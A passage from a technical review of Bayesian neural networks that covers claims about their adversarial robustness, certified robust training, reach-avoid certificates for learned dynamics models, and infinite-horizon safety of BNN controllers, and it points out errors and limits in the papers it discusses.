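Such random responses are central to an argument that BNNs are naturally robust. Suppose that every training input has x₂ = 0, and the model is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The data fix w₁ at, say, 1, but w₂ keeps its prior, a standard Gaussian. Raising x₂ increases the output of half the networks and lowers that of the other half, so the average output does not change, and its gradient gives an attacker no direction in which to move x₂.

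Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, extend this idea to neural networks in three steps:

1. They assume that the possible inputs form a smooth surface, the data manifold, with fewer dimensions than the input space. With infinite width, infinite data and complete training, every network in the posterior fits the data perfectly on this surface. The networks can differ only in how they respond when an input leaves it.
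2. For each such network, there is another with the same outputs on the surface and the opposite slope away from it.
3. Under an uninformative prior, both networks have equal posterior weight, so their slopes cancel in the average.

The conclusion applies to the average output, not to P_safe. In the example with w₁ = 1, suppose x₁ is 1, x₂ ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, and outputs from 0.9 to 1.1 are safe. The average output is 1 for all these inputs, so the BNN has decision robustness. But a single network is safe only if w₂ is between −0.5 and 0.5, so P_safe is 0.38.

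Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that the infinite limit never occurs in practice and that no rigorous test shows how close a given BNN is to it. The theorem also requires the exact posterior. Another difficulty is that it concerns the gradient where the loss is zero. A smooth loss that can't be negative has its minimum there, so the gradient is zero for every network, Bayesian or not.

In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) instead prove a result about the network's output, and describe the cancellation in the earlier paper as a conjecture. They point out that cancellation requires networks with opposite slopes to exist and to have equal posterior probability.

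Their proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide BNN becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. For a fully connected network, the mean prediction at x depends on x only through its dot products with itself and with the training inputs. If x and the training inputs all lie in a linear subspace, such as a plane through the origin, moving x at right angles to the subspace leaves its dot products with the training inputs unchanged. The move changes the dot product of x with itself only in proportion to the square of the distance moved, so the mean prediction has zero slope at x in that direction.

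This version works for any amount of data, but real images do not form a linear subspace. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately when the surface is nearly flat around x. They also note that only the mean slope is zero, while individual networks generally have nonzero slopes. A zero slope at one point also doesn't rule out a large change farther away. For example, the function 1 − x₂² is flat at x₂ = 0 but falls to 0 at x₂ = 1.

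### The attack experiments

Carbone and colleagues attacked 500 MNIST images, changing each pixel by at most 0.1. Under projected gradient descent, the HMC network was 97.0% accurate and the VI network 93.8%. Random changes of the same size lowered the HMC network's accuracy more, to 85.0%. Carbone and colleagues took this as evidence that vanishing gradients make gradient attacks ineffective. But it also means that the gradient attack missed adversarial examples for at least 12% of the images.

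Feng and colleagues examined the code and found three problems. The attack averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses instead of taking the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. The program applied the softmax twice. Large scores also caused numerical overflow, which made many gradients exactly zero. Feng and colleagues fixed these problems and reran the attacks, using 40 steps for projected gradient descent where Carbone and colleagues had used 15. The table shows accuracy on MNIST under attack.

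| Posterior | Attack | Published in 2020 | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | Fast gradient sign | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC | Projected gradient descent | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| VI | Fast gradient sign | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| VI | Projected gradient descent | 93.8% | 0.1% |

The table of corrected results does not list the permitted change per pixel, but Feng and colleagues use 0.3 in their other MNIST tests. If they used 0.3 here too, part of the drop comes from a stronger attack.

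Their comparison with ordinary networks does not have this problem. They trained convolutional BNNs with HMC, dropout and two kinds of VI, and attacked them and an ordinary network in the same way. On MNIST, accuracy under projected gradient descent was 0.6% for HMC and 1.1% for the ordinary network. On pictures of clothing, with changes of up to 0.1, it was 6.7% for HMC and 8.0% for the ordinary network. They found no significant difference for smaller changes either.

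Feng and colleagues dispute that the theory of the infinite limit explains how real BNNs behave, but not the theory itself. Bortolussi and colleagues report that their BNNs also resisted gradient-free attacks, but a failed attack of any kind does not show that a better one would fail. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, found BNNs significantly more robust to attacks generated against an ordinary network, but this is little evidence of robustness to attacks that target the BNN itself.

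Uncertainty did not reliably expose the attacks. Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones, and averaged the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, a random one 50% and the worst possible one 12.5%. Against their strongest attack on MNIST, VI scored 20%, so it mostly rejected clean images. HMC scored 60%, better than chance, although the paper describes all the methods as failing. On the clothing images, HMC scored 41%.

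### Training a BNN to be certifiable

Since ordinary Bayesian training doesn't reliably produce robustness, Wicker and colleagues made it part of the likelihood in their 2021 paper. Let σ_y(f^w(x)) be the probability that the network with weights w gives to the correct class y. For each training image, they replace this probability with

λ σ_y(f^w(x)) + (1 − λ) min over x′ of σ_y(f^w(x′)),

where x′ ranges over all inputs within η of x. Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary likelihood. Most of their experiments used λ = 0.25, which puts three quarters of the weight on the worst case.

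Suppose two networks both give the correct class a probability of 0.95 on an image, but under attack that probability never falls below 0.6 for the first network and falls to 0.1 for the second. The ordinary likelihood is the same for both. The new likelihood is 0.69 for the first and 0.31 for the second, a ratio of 2.2. Over ten such images, the ratio grows to about 2,700, so the posterior moves strongly towards the robust network.

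Finding the exact minimum is too hard, so Wicker and colleagues use IBP to compute a lower bound on it. Training evaluates one sampled weight vector at a time, so the weights are fixed and only the input is an interval. The bound is differentiable, so VI can use it in gradient descent and HMC in its equations of motion. Wicker and colleagues increase η gradually during training, to a final value 10% above the change they want to certify.

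Five inference methods were tested on a network with 512 hidden neurons, allowing changes of up to 0.1 per MNIST pixel. With the ordinary likelihood, no image could be certified under any method, even Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which had resisted attacks by projected gradient descent. Using that attack during training to estimate the worst case raised accuracy under attack to about 80%, but still no image could be certified. Training with interval bound propagation (IBP) gave similar accuracy, and up to 75% of the test images could be certified. The best results on other datasets were 73% for pictures of clothing and 50% for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 1/255. IBP training also roughly doubled the largest certifiable change.

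These certificates apply to the averaged prediction of a fixed list of sampled networks and do not bound P_safe. Wicker and colleagues run IBP on each network and average the results, so they use no weight boxes. If a system draws new networks for every prediction, the guarantee becomes statistical.

Accuracy fell only slightly on MNIST, but CIFAR-10 accuracy was only around 60%. Robust training also lowered the accuracy of Wicker and colleagues' two-sign traffic classifier by 26 percentage points. For one form of VI, lowering λ from 0.75 to 0.25 raised the certified share of MNIST images by about 50 percentage points. Setting η too high made learning harder.

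The 2021 paper also reports that IBP training improves uncertainty on unfamiliar images. However, the paper's formula averages the entropies of the sampled networks. An ordinary network also has this part of the uncertainty, so the result doesn't show that the sampled networks disagree more. On CIFAR-10, entropy rose with every method tested, which could partly reflect a general loss of confidence.

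### What the modified likelihood means

A standard posterior describes which weights are plausible given the data. The new likelihood changes what the posterior means. Wicker and colleagues describe this likelihood as a well-defined probability, but its values across labels do not add up to 1, because the worst input differs from label to label.

For example, suppose a two-class network gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 on an image and probabilities from 0.6 to 0.95 on the permitted inputs around it. With λ = 0.25, the likelihood is 0.675 for label 1 and 0.0625 for label 2, a total of about 0.74.

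One interpretation treats each training example as a report that the network kept the correct label when an adversary attacked with probability 1 − λ. The missing 0.26 is then the probability that the network fails to keep the correct label, summed over the two possible correct labels, but no single experiment corresponds to that sum. A cleaner interpretation stops treating the expression as a probability over labels and uses its negative logarithm as a loss.

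Generalised Bayesian inference replaces the negative log-likelihood with a loss that the user chooses. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) applies it to linear models, defining a robust posterior as the distribution that minimises a variational objective with an adversarial loss. Its certificates concern the expected loss on new data, with or without an attack, not the safety of every input in a region.

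Under either reading, the training data now include a requirement that nobody observed. A P_safe of 0.9 still means that 90% of the networks drawn from this posterior are safe, which is what matters to someone deploying them, but it no longer means that the observed data alone make safe weights 90% probable. Training with IBP adds a further bias, because the posterior also penalises robust networks for which IBP gives loose bounds.

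### From the approximate posterior to the exact one

Even with an ordinary likelihood, a certificate applies to the approximation q, not to the exact posterior p. This can be hard to see from the notation. For example, Wicker and colleagues (2023) write p(w|D) for the estimate that VI or HMC produces.

The total variation distance d between q and p is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of weights. P_safe is the probability of one such set, the maximal safe weight set, so

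|P_safe under q − P_safe under p| ≤ d.

If a verifier certifies that P_safe is at least 0.95 under q, and d is at most 0.1, then P_safe is at least 0.85 under the exact posterior. The mean probability of a class also differs by at most d between q and the exact posterior, because it is an average of numbers between 0 and 1. The mean output in regression has no such limit.

Finding d is difficult. Pinsker's inequality gives d ≤ √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence of q from p that VI is designed to minimise. But the training loss differs from KL by a constant, log p(D), which nobody can compute for a realistic network, so a low loss doesn't show that d is small.

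In a large network, d can be close to 1 even when q looks accurate. Suppose that q and p are both independent Gaussians over 1,000 weights with the same means, but q's standard deviations are 10% too small. The small errors add up, and d is about 0.98, so the inequality gives almost no information. The effect on a certificate can still be slight. A certified box that extends five of q's standard deviations on either side of each mean contains 0.9994 of q's probability and 0.993 of p's.

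Symmetry makes d even less informative. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. With 128 neurons in a layer, the exact posterior usually has 128! equivalent copies of each solution, while a narrow Gaussian covers only one of them. This alone puts d extremely close to 1, although it has no effect on safety. The inequality also holds when d is measured between the distributions over functions, because safety depends only on the function. That distance avoids the symmetry problem, but it is also unknown.

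HMC produces a finite list of weight vectors. A continuous posterior gives any finite list a probability of zero, so the distance between the two is exactly 1. The list can support only a statistical claim about the exact posterior, and only if the chain has run long enough. In the 2021 MNIST experiments, Wicker and colleagues discarded three initial iterations and kept 25 samples. If these were independent draws from the exact posterior and all 25 were safe, they would show only that P_safe is at least 0.89 with 95% confidence. Samples from such a short chain may be neither independent nor representative of the posterior.

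## Reaching a goal safely with a learned Bayesian model of the dynamics

The certificates described so far cover a single pass through a network. A robot that plans with a learned model feeds each prediction back into the model to get the next one, so an error at one step affects every later step. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) bounds the probability that such a chain of predictions reaches a goal safely. *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2024) adds new ways to choose actions and a larger set of experiments.

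### The reach-avoid problem

The state x_k is a vector of n numbers, such as positions and velocities. At each step, a policy π_k chooses the action u_k = π_k(x_k), and the BNN predicts the next state:

x_{k+1} = f^w(x_k, u_k) + e_k.

The noise e_k is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Here the BNN models the dynamics, and the policy is a lookup table or an ordinary network.

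Let G be the set of goal states and S the set of safe states outside the goal. Any other state, such as a position inside an obstacle, is unsafe. A trajectory succeeds if it enters G within N steps and stays in S until then.

Let V_k(x) be the probability of success from state x at step k. It is 1 in the goal and 0 in an unsafe state. In a safe state it is 0 if no steps remain, and otherwise

V_k(x) = E[ V_{k+1}(x_{k+1}) | x_k = x ],

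where the average runs over the weights and the noise. V₀(x) is the required probability, but the average has no closed form for a neural network.

### Stepping back from the goal

Wicker and colleagues divide the states into cells and compute a number L_k(c) for each cell c that is never above V_k(x) for any x in c. At the final step, L_N is 1 for cells inside the goal and 0 for all others. The algorithm then moves back one step at a time. For each safe cell, it does the following:

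1. Bound the policy's actions over the whole cell.
2. Draw a weight vector from the posterior and build a weight box J around it.
3. Use IBP or LBP to enclose the next states that any network in J can predict from any state in the cell.
4. Widen this enclosure by r in every direction to allow for noise.
5. Find m, the lowest value of L_{k+1} among the cells that the enclosure touches. If it touches an unsafe state, m is 0.

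With disjoint boxes J₁, J₂, … and their values m₁, m₂, …, the bound is

L_k(c) = βⁿ Σ_i P(J_i) m_i.

The factor βⁿ accounts for the noise. The user chooses β, the probability that the noise in one coordinate stays between −r and r. All n coordinates stay within these limits with probability βⁿ, and the bound counts every other outcome as a failure. Wicker and colleagues use β = 0.99, which makes r about 2.58σ.

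The algorithm uses a coarser sum. It sets a threshold equal to the highest L_{k+1} among nearby cells, keeps only boxes whose m is at least the threshold, and multiplies their total probability by the threshold and by βⁿ. The bound is valid for any threshold, but a poorly chosen threshold makes it low.

The noise factor compounds with each step, so a cell that needs j steps to reach the goal can't have a bound above β^(nj). With four coordinates and β = 0.99, this limit is 0.961 for one step, 0.669 for ten and 0.134 for fifty. Raising β to 0.9999 raises the limit for fifty steps to 0.980, but it also increases r to about 3.89σ, so the enclosures touch more cells.

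### Two steps and three cells

Consider an agent on a line with a far cell [0, 1), a near cell [1, 2) and a goal [2, 3). All other positions are unsafe. The learned model is

x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + w·u_k + e_k,

where w has a Gaussian posterior with mean 1.75 and standard deviation 0.1. The policy always chooses u = 1, and the noise stays within r = 0.05 with probability 0.99.

With one step left, the near cell contributes between 0.5 and 1 to the next position. If w lies between 1.55 and 1.95, every position in the cell reaches the goal for any noise within its limits. The posterior probability of this interval is 0.9545, so the bound is 0.99 × 0.9545 = 0.945. For the far cell, w would have to lie between 2.05 and 2.45, which gives a bound of only 0.001.

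With two steps left, any w between 1.05 and 2.45 takes the whole far cell into the near cell or the goal. The probability that w falls in this range is 0.99, and the lowest bound among the cells reached is 0.945, so the far cell's bound is 0.99 × 0.945 ≈ 0.936.

In the near cell, values of w between 1.55 and 1.95 have posterior probability 0.9545 and again lead to the goal, which counts as 1. Lower values have posterior probability 0.023 and lead at worst to another position in the near cell, which counts as 0.945. The bound is 0.99 × (0.9545 + 0.023 × 0.945) ≈ 0.966.

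| Cell | No steps left | One step left | Two steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0 | 0.001 | 0.936 |
| Near | 0 | 0.945 | 0.966 |
| Goal | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The true probability of success from any position in the far cell is above 0.99. The bound is lower partly because of the noise factor and partly because it requires one value of w to work for the whole near cell. Cutting the near cell in half raises the one-step bound to 0.967 for each half and the far cell's two-step bound to 0.958.

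### New weights at every step, or one draw per trajectory

The recursion multiplies the probability of a good step by a bound on what happens afterwards. This is valid if the model draws new weights at every step, which Wicker and colleagues (2024) state theirs does. But a posterior over dynamics usually describes uncertainty about one fixed system, such as a robot whose mass is unknown but doesn't change from one step to the next.

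Suppose that 1% of the networks predict a crash from every state and the rest never do. The agent must survive 50 steps. Drawing one network for the whole trajectory gives a survival probability of 0.99, while drawing a new network at every step gives 0.99^50 ≈ 0.61.

Drawing new weights at each step can also overestimate the probability of success. Suppose half of the networks predict that a robot's motor can push it over a ledge, and the other half predict that the robot stays where it is. The robot has ten attempts. If new weights are drawn for each attempt, the robot gets over at least once with probability 1 − 0.5^10 ≈ 0.999. If the weights are fixed, the probability is 0.5, because a motor that is too weak fails every time. A certificate that the probability is at least 0.99 would therefore be correct with new weights but far too high with fixed weights.

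Wicker and colleagues describe redrawing the weights at every step as common and cite *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2016). However, Depeweg and colleagues draw each weight vector once and keep it for a whole simulated trajectory. The confusion may come from their formula for the expected cost. Its first line averages over new weights at every step and its second line uses a single draw, and the two are not equal in general.

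*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) uses an ensemble, a small set of separately trained networks, and compares keeping one network for each trajectory with picking a new one at every step. It argues that keeping one network suits dynamics that don't change over time. In its experiments, the way of passing uncertainty from step to step had little effect on the rewards. This result is weak evidence about certificates, because the planner chose a new action sequence after observing each real state, which limits how far prediction errors can build up.

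The method can be adapted to fixed weights. For each weight box J_i, run the whole recursion with weights restricted to that box and without the factor P(J_i), and call the result L₀^(i)(c). The probability of success from cell c is then at least

Σ_i P(J_i) L₀^(i)(c).

In the three-cell example, the box from 1.55 to 1.95 gives 0.9545 × 0.99² ≈ 0.936, the same as before, because the weights pose a real risk only at the second step. The adaptation takes more computation because it needs a separate recursion for every box. Wicker and colleagues don't use it in either paper.

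### Using the bounds to choose actions

The recursion can also improve the policy. The algorithm tries several actions in each cell and keeps the one with the highest bound. In the example, the far cell with one step left has a bound of 0.001 for u = 1 but 0.860 for u = 1.3. With two steps left, u = 1 is better, because it gives 0.936, while u = 1.3 risks overshooting the goal and gives 0.899. The best action therefore depends on the number of steps left as well as on the state.

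Wicker and colleagues divide the range of actions into a grid. For each action, they draw 250 networks from the posterior, find the lowest bound among the cells each network can reach, and average these bounds. For a Gaussian posterior, this average is a statistical estimate that can guide the choice of action, but a certificate requires a separate calculation with weight boxes. Their theorem on optimal policies contains a misprint. It multiplies each probability by the upper end of an interval of success probabilities, but only the lower end gives a valid bound.

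A table of actions becomes too large when there are many states, so the 2024 article also trains a neural network policy for each time step, working backwards from the last. A is the set of states where the bound at the next step is high, and R is the set where it is low. Gradient descent adjusts the policy so that networks sampled from the BNN predict next states close to A and far from R. To make the policy robust, the loss uses the worst state in a small neighbourhood of each training state. The printed loss has its signs reversed, so minimising it as written would drive the agent towards R.

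In 2021, Wicker and colleagues instead proposed training the policy by gradient descent on the certified bound together with the usual reward. Either way, training may find a poor policy, but a certificate computed afterwards is still sound.

### Certified bounds and simulations

The 2021 experiments used a Gaussian posterior from VI and an initial policy from a standard planning algorithm. For three tasks, Wicker and colleagues compared the certified bound with the share of 100 simulated trajectories that succeeded. They averaged the bounds over the trajectories' starting cells, which were all close to the goal.

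| Agent and task | State coordinates | Initial policy: simulated | Initial policy: certified | Improved policy: simulated | Improved policy: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puck, open space | 4 | 0.738 | 0.444 | 0.986 | 0.960 |
| Car, zigzag course | 3 | 1.00 | 0.786 | 1.00 | 0.855 |
| Hovercraft, open space | 5 | 1.00 | 0.668 | 1.00 | 0.971 |

The bounds for the improved policies were much closer to their simulated success rates. Actual performance also improved for the puck, whose initial policy had not pushed hard enough in one direction. The bounds were weaker farther from the goal. In a task with an obstacle, the bound was 0 for cells directly behind the obstacle, although simulated trajectories from those cells reached the goal.

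The 2024 experiments used a puck, whose state was two position and two velocity coordinates, in three obstacle layouts. The BNN had one hidden layer of 50 neurons, and its posterior came from HMC. In the next table, "certified cells" are those with a bound above 0, and the average bound is taken over all cells.

| Layout | Policy | Simulated success | Average bound | Certified cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
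| One obstacle | Initial | 0.789 | 0.212 | 63.9% |
| One obstacle | Improved | 0.94 | 0.789 | 80.8% |
| Three obstacles | Initial | 0.805 | 0.192 | 48.4% |
| Three obstacles | Improved | 0.94 | 0.597 | 62.4% |
| Zigzag | Initial | 0.815 | 0.189 | 19.3% |
| Zigzag | Improved | 1.00 | 0.710 | 91.0% |

The average bound rose by a factor of 3.1 to 3.8, although the article's introduction claims an improvement of eight to nine times for one task. The article shows its simulations starting from a single initial state, while the bound is an average over the whole state space, so the gap between simulated success and the average bound doesn't measure how tight the bound is. The article also describes its plotted trajectories as simulations of the BNN in one place and of the real environment in another.

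Training the initial policy and BNN took about ten minutes. Certifying a policy over 50 steps took six hours on 90 logical processor cores, and finding an improved policy took eight hours.

Deeper networks gave weaker bounds. With 12 neurons per layer, the average bound was 0.811 for one hidden layer, 0.763 for two and 0.621 for three. Drawing more samples raised the three-layer average to 0.867 but took 1.5 times as long. Much of the decline therefore came from using too few samples.

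### Averages above the limit

Some of these figures conflict with the stated method. With four state coordinates and β = 0.99, no cell outside the goal can have a bound above 0.961. For the improved policy in the one-obstacle layout, dividing the average bound by the share of certified cells gives 0.789/0.808 ≈ 0.976, which is above that limit.

Goal cells have a bound of 1 and could raise the average, but they would have to make up at least 30% of all cells to raise it enough. They can make up at most 21%, because the initial policy's average in the same layout would include the same goal cells and is only 0.212. If the averages exclude goal cells, the conflict is worse.

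A possible cause is that the pseudocode for choosing actions leaves out the factor βⁿ. If the published bounds came from that pseudocode, they would be too high by at least 4% for every cell outside the goal, and by more for cells several steps from it.

The 2021 value for the hovercraft, 0.971, is also above the limit for five coordinates, 0.951, unless some trajectories started in the goal. These earlier bounds also depend on adding up weight boxes. Batten and colleagues found an error in that step of the 2020 program, but they did not examine the program for reach-avoid problems.

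### The number of cells

If each of n state coordinates is divided into m intervals, there are mⁿ cells, and the algorithm must process every cell at each of N steps. With ten intervals per coordinate, four coordinates give 10,000 cells, eight give 100 million and 23 give 10²³. Two of the puck's policy tables had 35 × 35 × 5 × 5 = 30,625 cells. Trying t values for each of c action coordinates multiplies the work by t^c.

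Wicker and colleagues limited this growth for an eight-coordinate ball robot by not dividing coordinates that did not directly affect safety. This is sound if each cell covers the full range of the undivided coordinates, but it makes the enclosures wider.

The 2021 paper also reports a result for a 25-dimensional car model, with 23 state coordinates and two actions. The certificate covers only one step, bounding the probability that the next action doesn't move the car away from the goal. The 2024 article reports a bound of about 0.5 in 48 dimensions, again for one step. Bound propagation can therefore handle many coordinates, but the division into cells has restricted multi-step certificates to small systems.

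### The learned model and the real system

All of these bounds describe trajectories of the BNN. In the one-obstacle layout, the average bound for the initial policy was 0.399 with VI and 0.212 with HMC, although the simulated success rates were similar, at 0.832 and 0.789. The VI posterior had five to ten times less uncertainty about the dynamics than the HMC posterior. Wicker and colleagues note that VI tends to underestimate uncertainty, so its higher bound may reflect overconfidence. After policy improvement, the bounds were 0.762 with VI and 0.789 with HMC.

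The possible effect of model error grows with the number of steps. Suppose that, for every state and action, the model's distribution of the next state is within total variation distance d of the real one. The model's probability of success can then differ from the real one by up to d per step, or N·d over N steps. With d = 0.01 and 50 steps, a certified bound of 0.79 guarantees only 0.29 for the real system. Wicker and colleagues do not estimate d, but they acknowledge that flawed posterior beliefs can make the certified probability differ from the true one.

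A policy chosen to maximise the bound may also steer the system toward states where the model's predictions are too favourable. Collecting new data with the improved policy and retraining the BNN would help expose such errors, but would require recomputing the certificate.

### Related work since 2025

No direct successor with multi-step BNN dynamics seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, but several papers address parts of the problem with other models. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) models the dynamics with an ordinary network and uses conformal prediction to set error margins around its predictions, based on the network's errors on real data not used to train it. The margins cover a new error with a chosen probability if the new data resemble the old, but changing the policy can break this condition. A second network approximates the margins,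 so gradient descent can train the policy for safety and reward together.

*Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) also adds modelling error to a network's predicted states. In its demonstration, a drifting car had hit obstacles while parking, and training produced a manoeuvre guaranteed to reach the goal and avoid them. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) combines linear bounds for networks with methods for continuous-time systems to train both dynamics models and controllers.

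*Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) is also Bayesian, but uses physical models with uncertain parameters instead of BNNs. It defines safety as the posterior probability that the trajectory stays in the safe set for all future time. Each trajectory has one fixed set of parameters, so this definition avoids the problem of redrawing the dynamics at every step.

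## Bayesian neural networks as controllers over unlimited time

In the reach-avoid problem, the BNN predicted the dynamics and the certificate covered a fixed number of steps. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, reverse the roles. A known function f gives the next state, and the BNN is the controller. At step t it draws weights w_t from its posterior and applies the resulting network π to the current state:

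x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), with u_t = π^{w_t}(x_t).

The system must never enter a given set of unsafe states, however long it runs.

### Why a small failure probability is not enough

Suppose the controller makes a fatal mistake with probability 0.001 at every step, independently of earlier steps. The system then survives 1,000 steps with probability 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37, and 10,000 steps with probability about 0.00005. At ten decisions per second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes. If the failure probability never drops below some fixed positive number, the system will eventually fail.

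A controller that draws one network and keeps it avoids this compounding. But Lechner and colleagues argue that even a 99.9% guarantee is too weak for a fleet of millions of vehicles, since thousands of them could carry an unsafe network. Simulation can't establish safety over unlimited time, because every simulated run ends after finitely many steps.

A Gaussian posterior gives nonzero probability to every region of the weight space, including regions where the network's actions are dangerous. Lechner and colleagues conclude that BNNs are usually unsafe without restrictions on their weights.

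### Restricting the controller to a safe weight box

They remedy this by finding a weight box W, centred on the posterior mean, such that the system stays safe for every sequence of weight vectors w₀, w₁, w₂, … in W. The controller then rejects any draw outside W and draws again. This is equivalent to sampling from the posterior restricted to W and rescaled to a total probability of 1.

The guarantee applies to this altered controller, which is certain to be safe if f is correct. Bounding P_safe instead leaves the posterior unchanged and measures how much of it is safe. If the original controller draws its weights once and keeps them, it is safe forever with probability at least P(W), so the box also gives a lower bound on P_safe. If it draws new weights at every step, the probability that the first t draws all fall in W is P(W)^t, which tends to zero, so the box gives no useful bound.

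### A set that the system cannot leave

To prove safety for all time, Lechner and colleagues look for a positive invariant, a set of states with three properties:

1. It contains every starting state.
2. It contains no unsafe state.
3. From any state in the set, every weight vector in W leads to a next state that is also in the set.

The system starts inside the set and no step can take it out, so by induction it never becomes unsafe. The proof has to cover only one step, but from every state in the set.

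Consider a system with one state variable, x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t + u_t, and the controller u_t = −w_t x_t. The next state is (1.5 − w_t)x_t. The weight w has a Gaussian posterior with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25. The system starts between −0.5 and 0.5, and is unsafe when |x| ≥ 1. A box with a margin of two standard deviations allows w from 0.5 to 1.5, so each step multiplies x by a factor between 0 and 1. The interval [−0.5, 0.5] is therefore a positive invariant, and the box is safe.

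A slightly wider box that includes w = 0.45 is unsafe. This weight multiplies x by 1.05 at each step, which moves x only from 0.5 to 0.525 in one step. But if the controller drew this value 15 times in a row, x would reach 1.04. A test of a single step from the starting states would not have detected this.

### Learning the invariant from counterexamples

For most systems, nobody can write an invariant by hand. Lechner and colleagues train an ordinary network g to represent one as the set of states where g(x) ≥ 0. Training starts with randomly sampled initial states, where g should be positive or zero, and randomly sampled unsafe states, where g should be negative.

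A solver then checks the three properties over all states. It first looks for a state x with g(x) ≥ 0 and a weight vector in W that together lead to a state x′ with g(x′) < 0, seeking the pair that maximizes g(x) − g(x′). It also searches for starting states where g is negative and unsafe states where g is nonnegative.

If the solver finds a violation, the algorithm adds it to the training data and retrains g. For a pair (x, x′), the loss contains the product of a penalty for including x and a penalty for excluding x′, so training can remove the violation by dropping x from the set or by adding x′. If the solver proves that no violations exist, g is a valid certificate, however it was trained.

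The algorithm starts with a narrow box and widens it after each success, reusing the last g and its training data. If it runs out of time, it returns "Unsafe", which means only that it found no invariant. Lechner and colleagues leave proving a weight box unsafe to future work.

Simulation can also supply training data in an optional first stage, which Lechner and colleagues call bootstrapping. The algorithm simulates short runs from random states and labels each state by whether its run ended in failure. Wrong labels can slow the search, but they can't produce a false certificate, because the solver still has to check g.

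### Encoding the random weights

The solver handles mixed-integer linear programs, so every condition must be linear apart from variables that equal 0 or 1. For a ReLU neuron with pre-activation ζ between ζ^L < 0 and ζ^U > 0, the standard encoding adds a variable a that is 0 or 1 and requires

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ζ, z ≤ aζ^U, z ≤ ζ − (1 − a)ζ^L.

When a = 1 these inequalities force z = ζ, and when a = 0 they force z = 0.

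In layers after the first, the inputs z can't be negative, so two linear inequalities per neuron can replace the products of weights and activations. If weight j has mean M_j and the bias has mean m, and each may differ from its mean by at most ε, then

Σ_j (M_j − ε)z_j + m − ε ≤ ζ ≤ Σ_j (M_j + ε)z_j + m + ε.

The first layer receives the state x, whose coordinates may be negative. For a negative coordinate, the larger weight gives the smaller product. Lechner and colleagues therefore split each coordinate into x_j⁺ = ReLU(x_j) and x_j⁻ = −ReLU(−x_j), which add up to x_j, and use

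Σ_j [ (M_j − ε)x_j⁺ + (M_j + ε)x_j⁻ ] + m − ε ≤ ζ,

ζ ≤ Σ_j [ (M_j + ε)x_j⁺ + (M_j − ε)x_j⁻ ] + m + ε.

Take the state (2, −1), mean weights 0.3 and 0.4, a mean bias of 0 and ε = 0.1. The lower limit is 0.2 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = −0.2, and the upper limit is 0.4 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.6.

The encoding is exact, so any violation the solver finds is real. The printed proof treats the output of a whole layer as a single number, but the argument works for each neuron separately because no two neurons share a weight.

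*Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) had already used mixed-integer programs for networks with interval weights, but to verify large ordinary networks. It merges neurons to get a smaller network that is easier to verify, and uses the intervals to cover the differences between the merged neurons. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (2023) instead encloses the outputs of a network with interval weights in a box, which avoids the need for a mixed-integer solver but can overestimate the output range.

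### Results on three control tasks

Lechner and colleagues tested three systems. The first is an unstable linear system with two state variables. The second is a pendulum that the controller must keep upright, with dynamics simplified to be piecewise linear. In the third, an agent moves up or down to avoid an approaching intruder. Each controller has one hidden layer of 16 neurons, and the network for the invariant has 12 or 32 neurons.

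For each task, they trained one controller whose weights are all random and another whose first-layer weights are fixed. The table gives the largest certified margin in standard deviations, with the running time in brackets. The last column gives the posterior probability that Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Systems with Bayesian Neural Network Controllers* for the box from the bootstrapped search.

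| Task and random weights | g trained once | Retrained on counterexamples | Retrained, with bootstrapping | Probability of the last box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, second layer | none (3 s) | 1.5 (569 s) | 2 (760 s) | 0.45 |
| Linear, all | 0.2 (3 s) | 0.5 (6 s) | 0.5 (96 s) | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹ |
| Pendulum, second layer | none (2 s) | 2 (220 s) | 2 (40 s) | 0.45 |
| Pendulum, all | none (2 s) | 0.2 (1,729 s) | 1.5 (877 s) | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
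| Collision, second layer | none (2 s) | none | 2 (154 s) | 0.09 |
| Collision, all | none (2 s) | none | 1.5 (225 s) | 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Without retraining, the method certified only one controller. Retraining on counterexamples was enough for the linear system and the pendulum, but collision avoidance also needed the simulated labels.

The description of the collision task contains a misprint. It places both starting states and collisions at a horizontal distance of 5, which would make some starting states unsafe. Collisions presumably happen at distance 0. The intruder moves one unit closer at each step, so each encounter ends after about five steps, which makes the task a weak test of safety over unlimited time.

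### The limit to small networks

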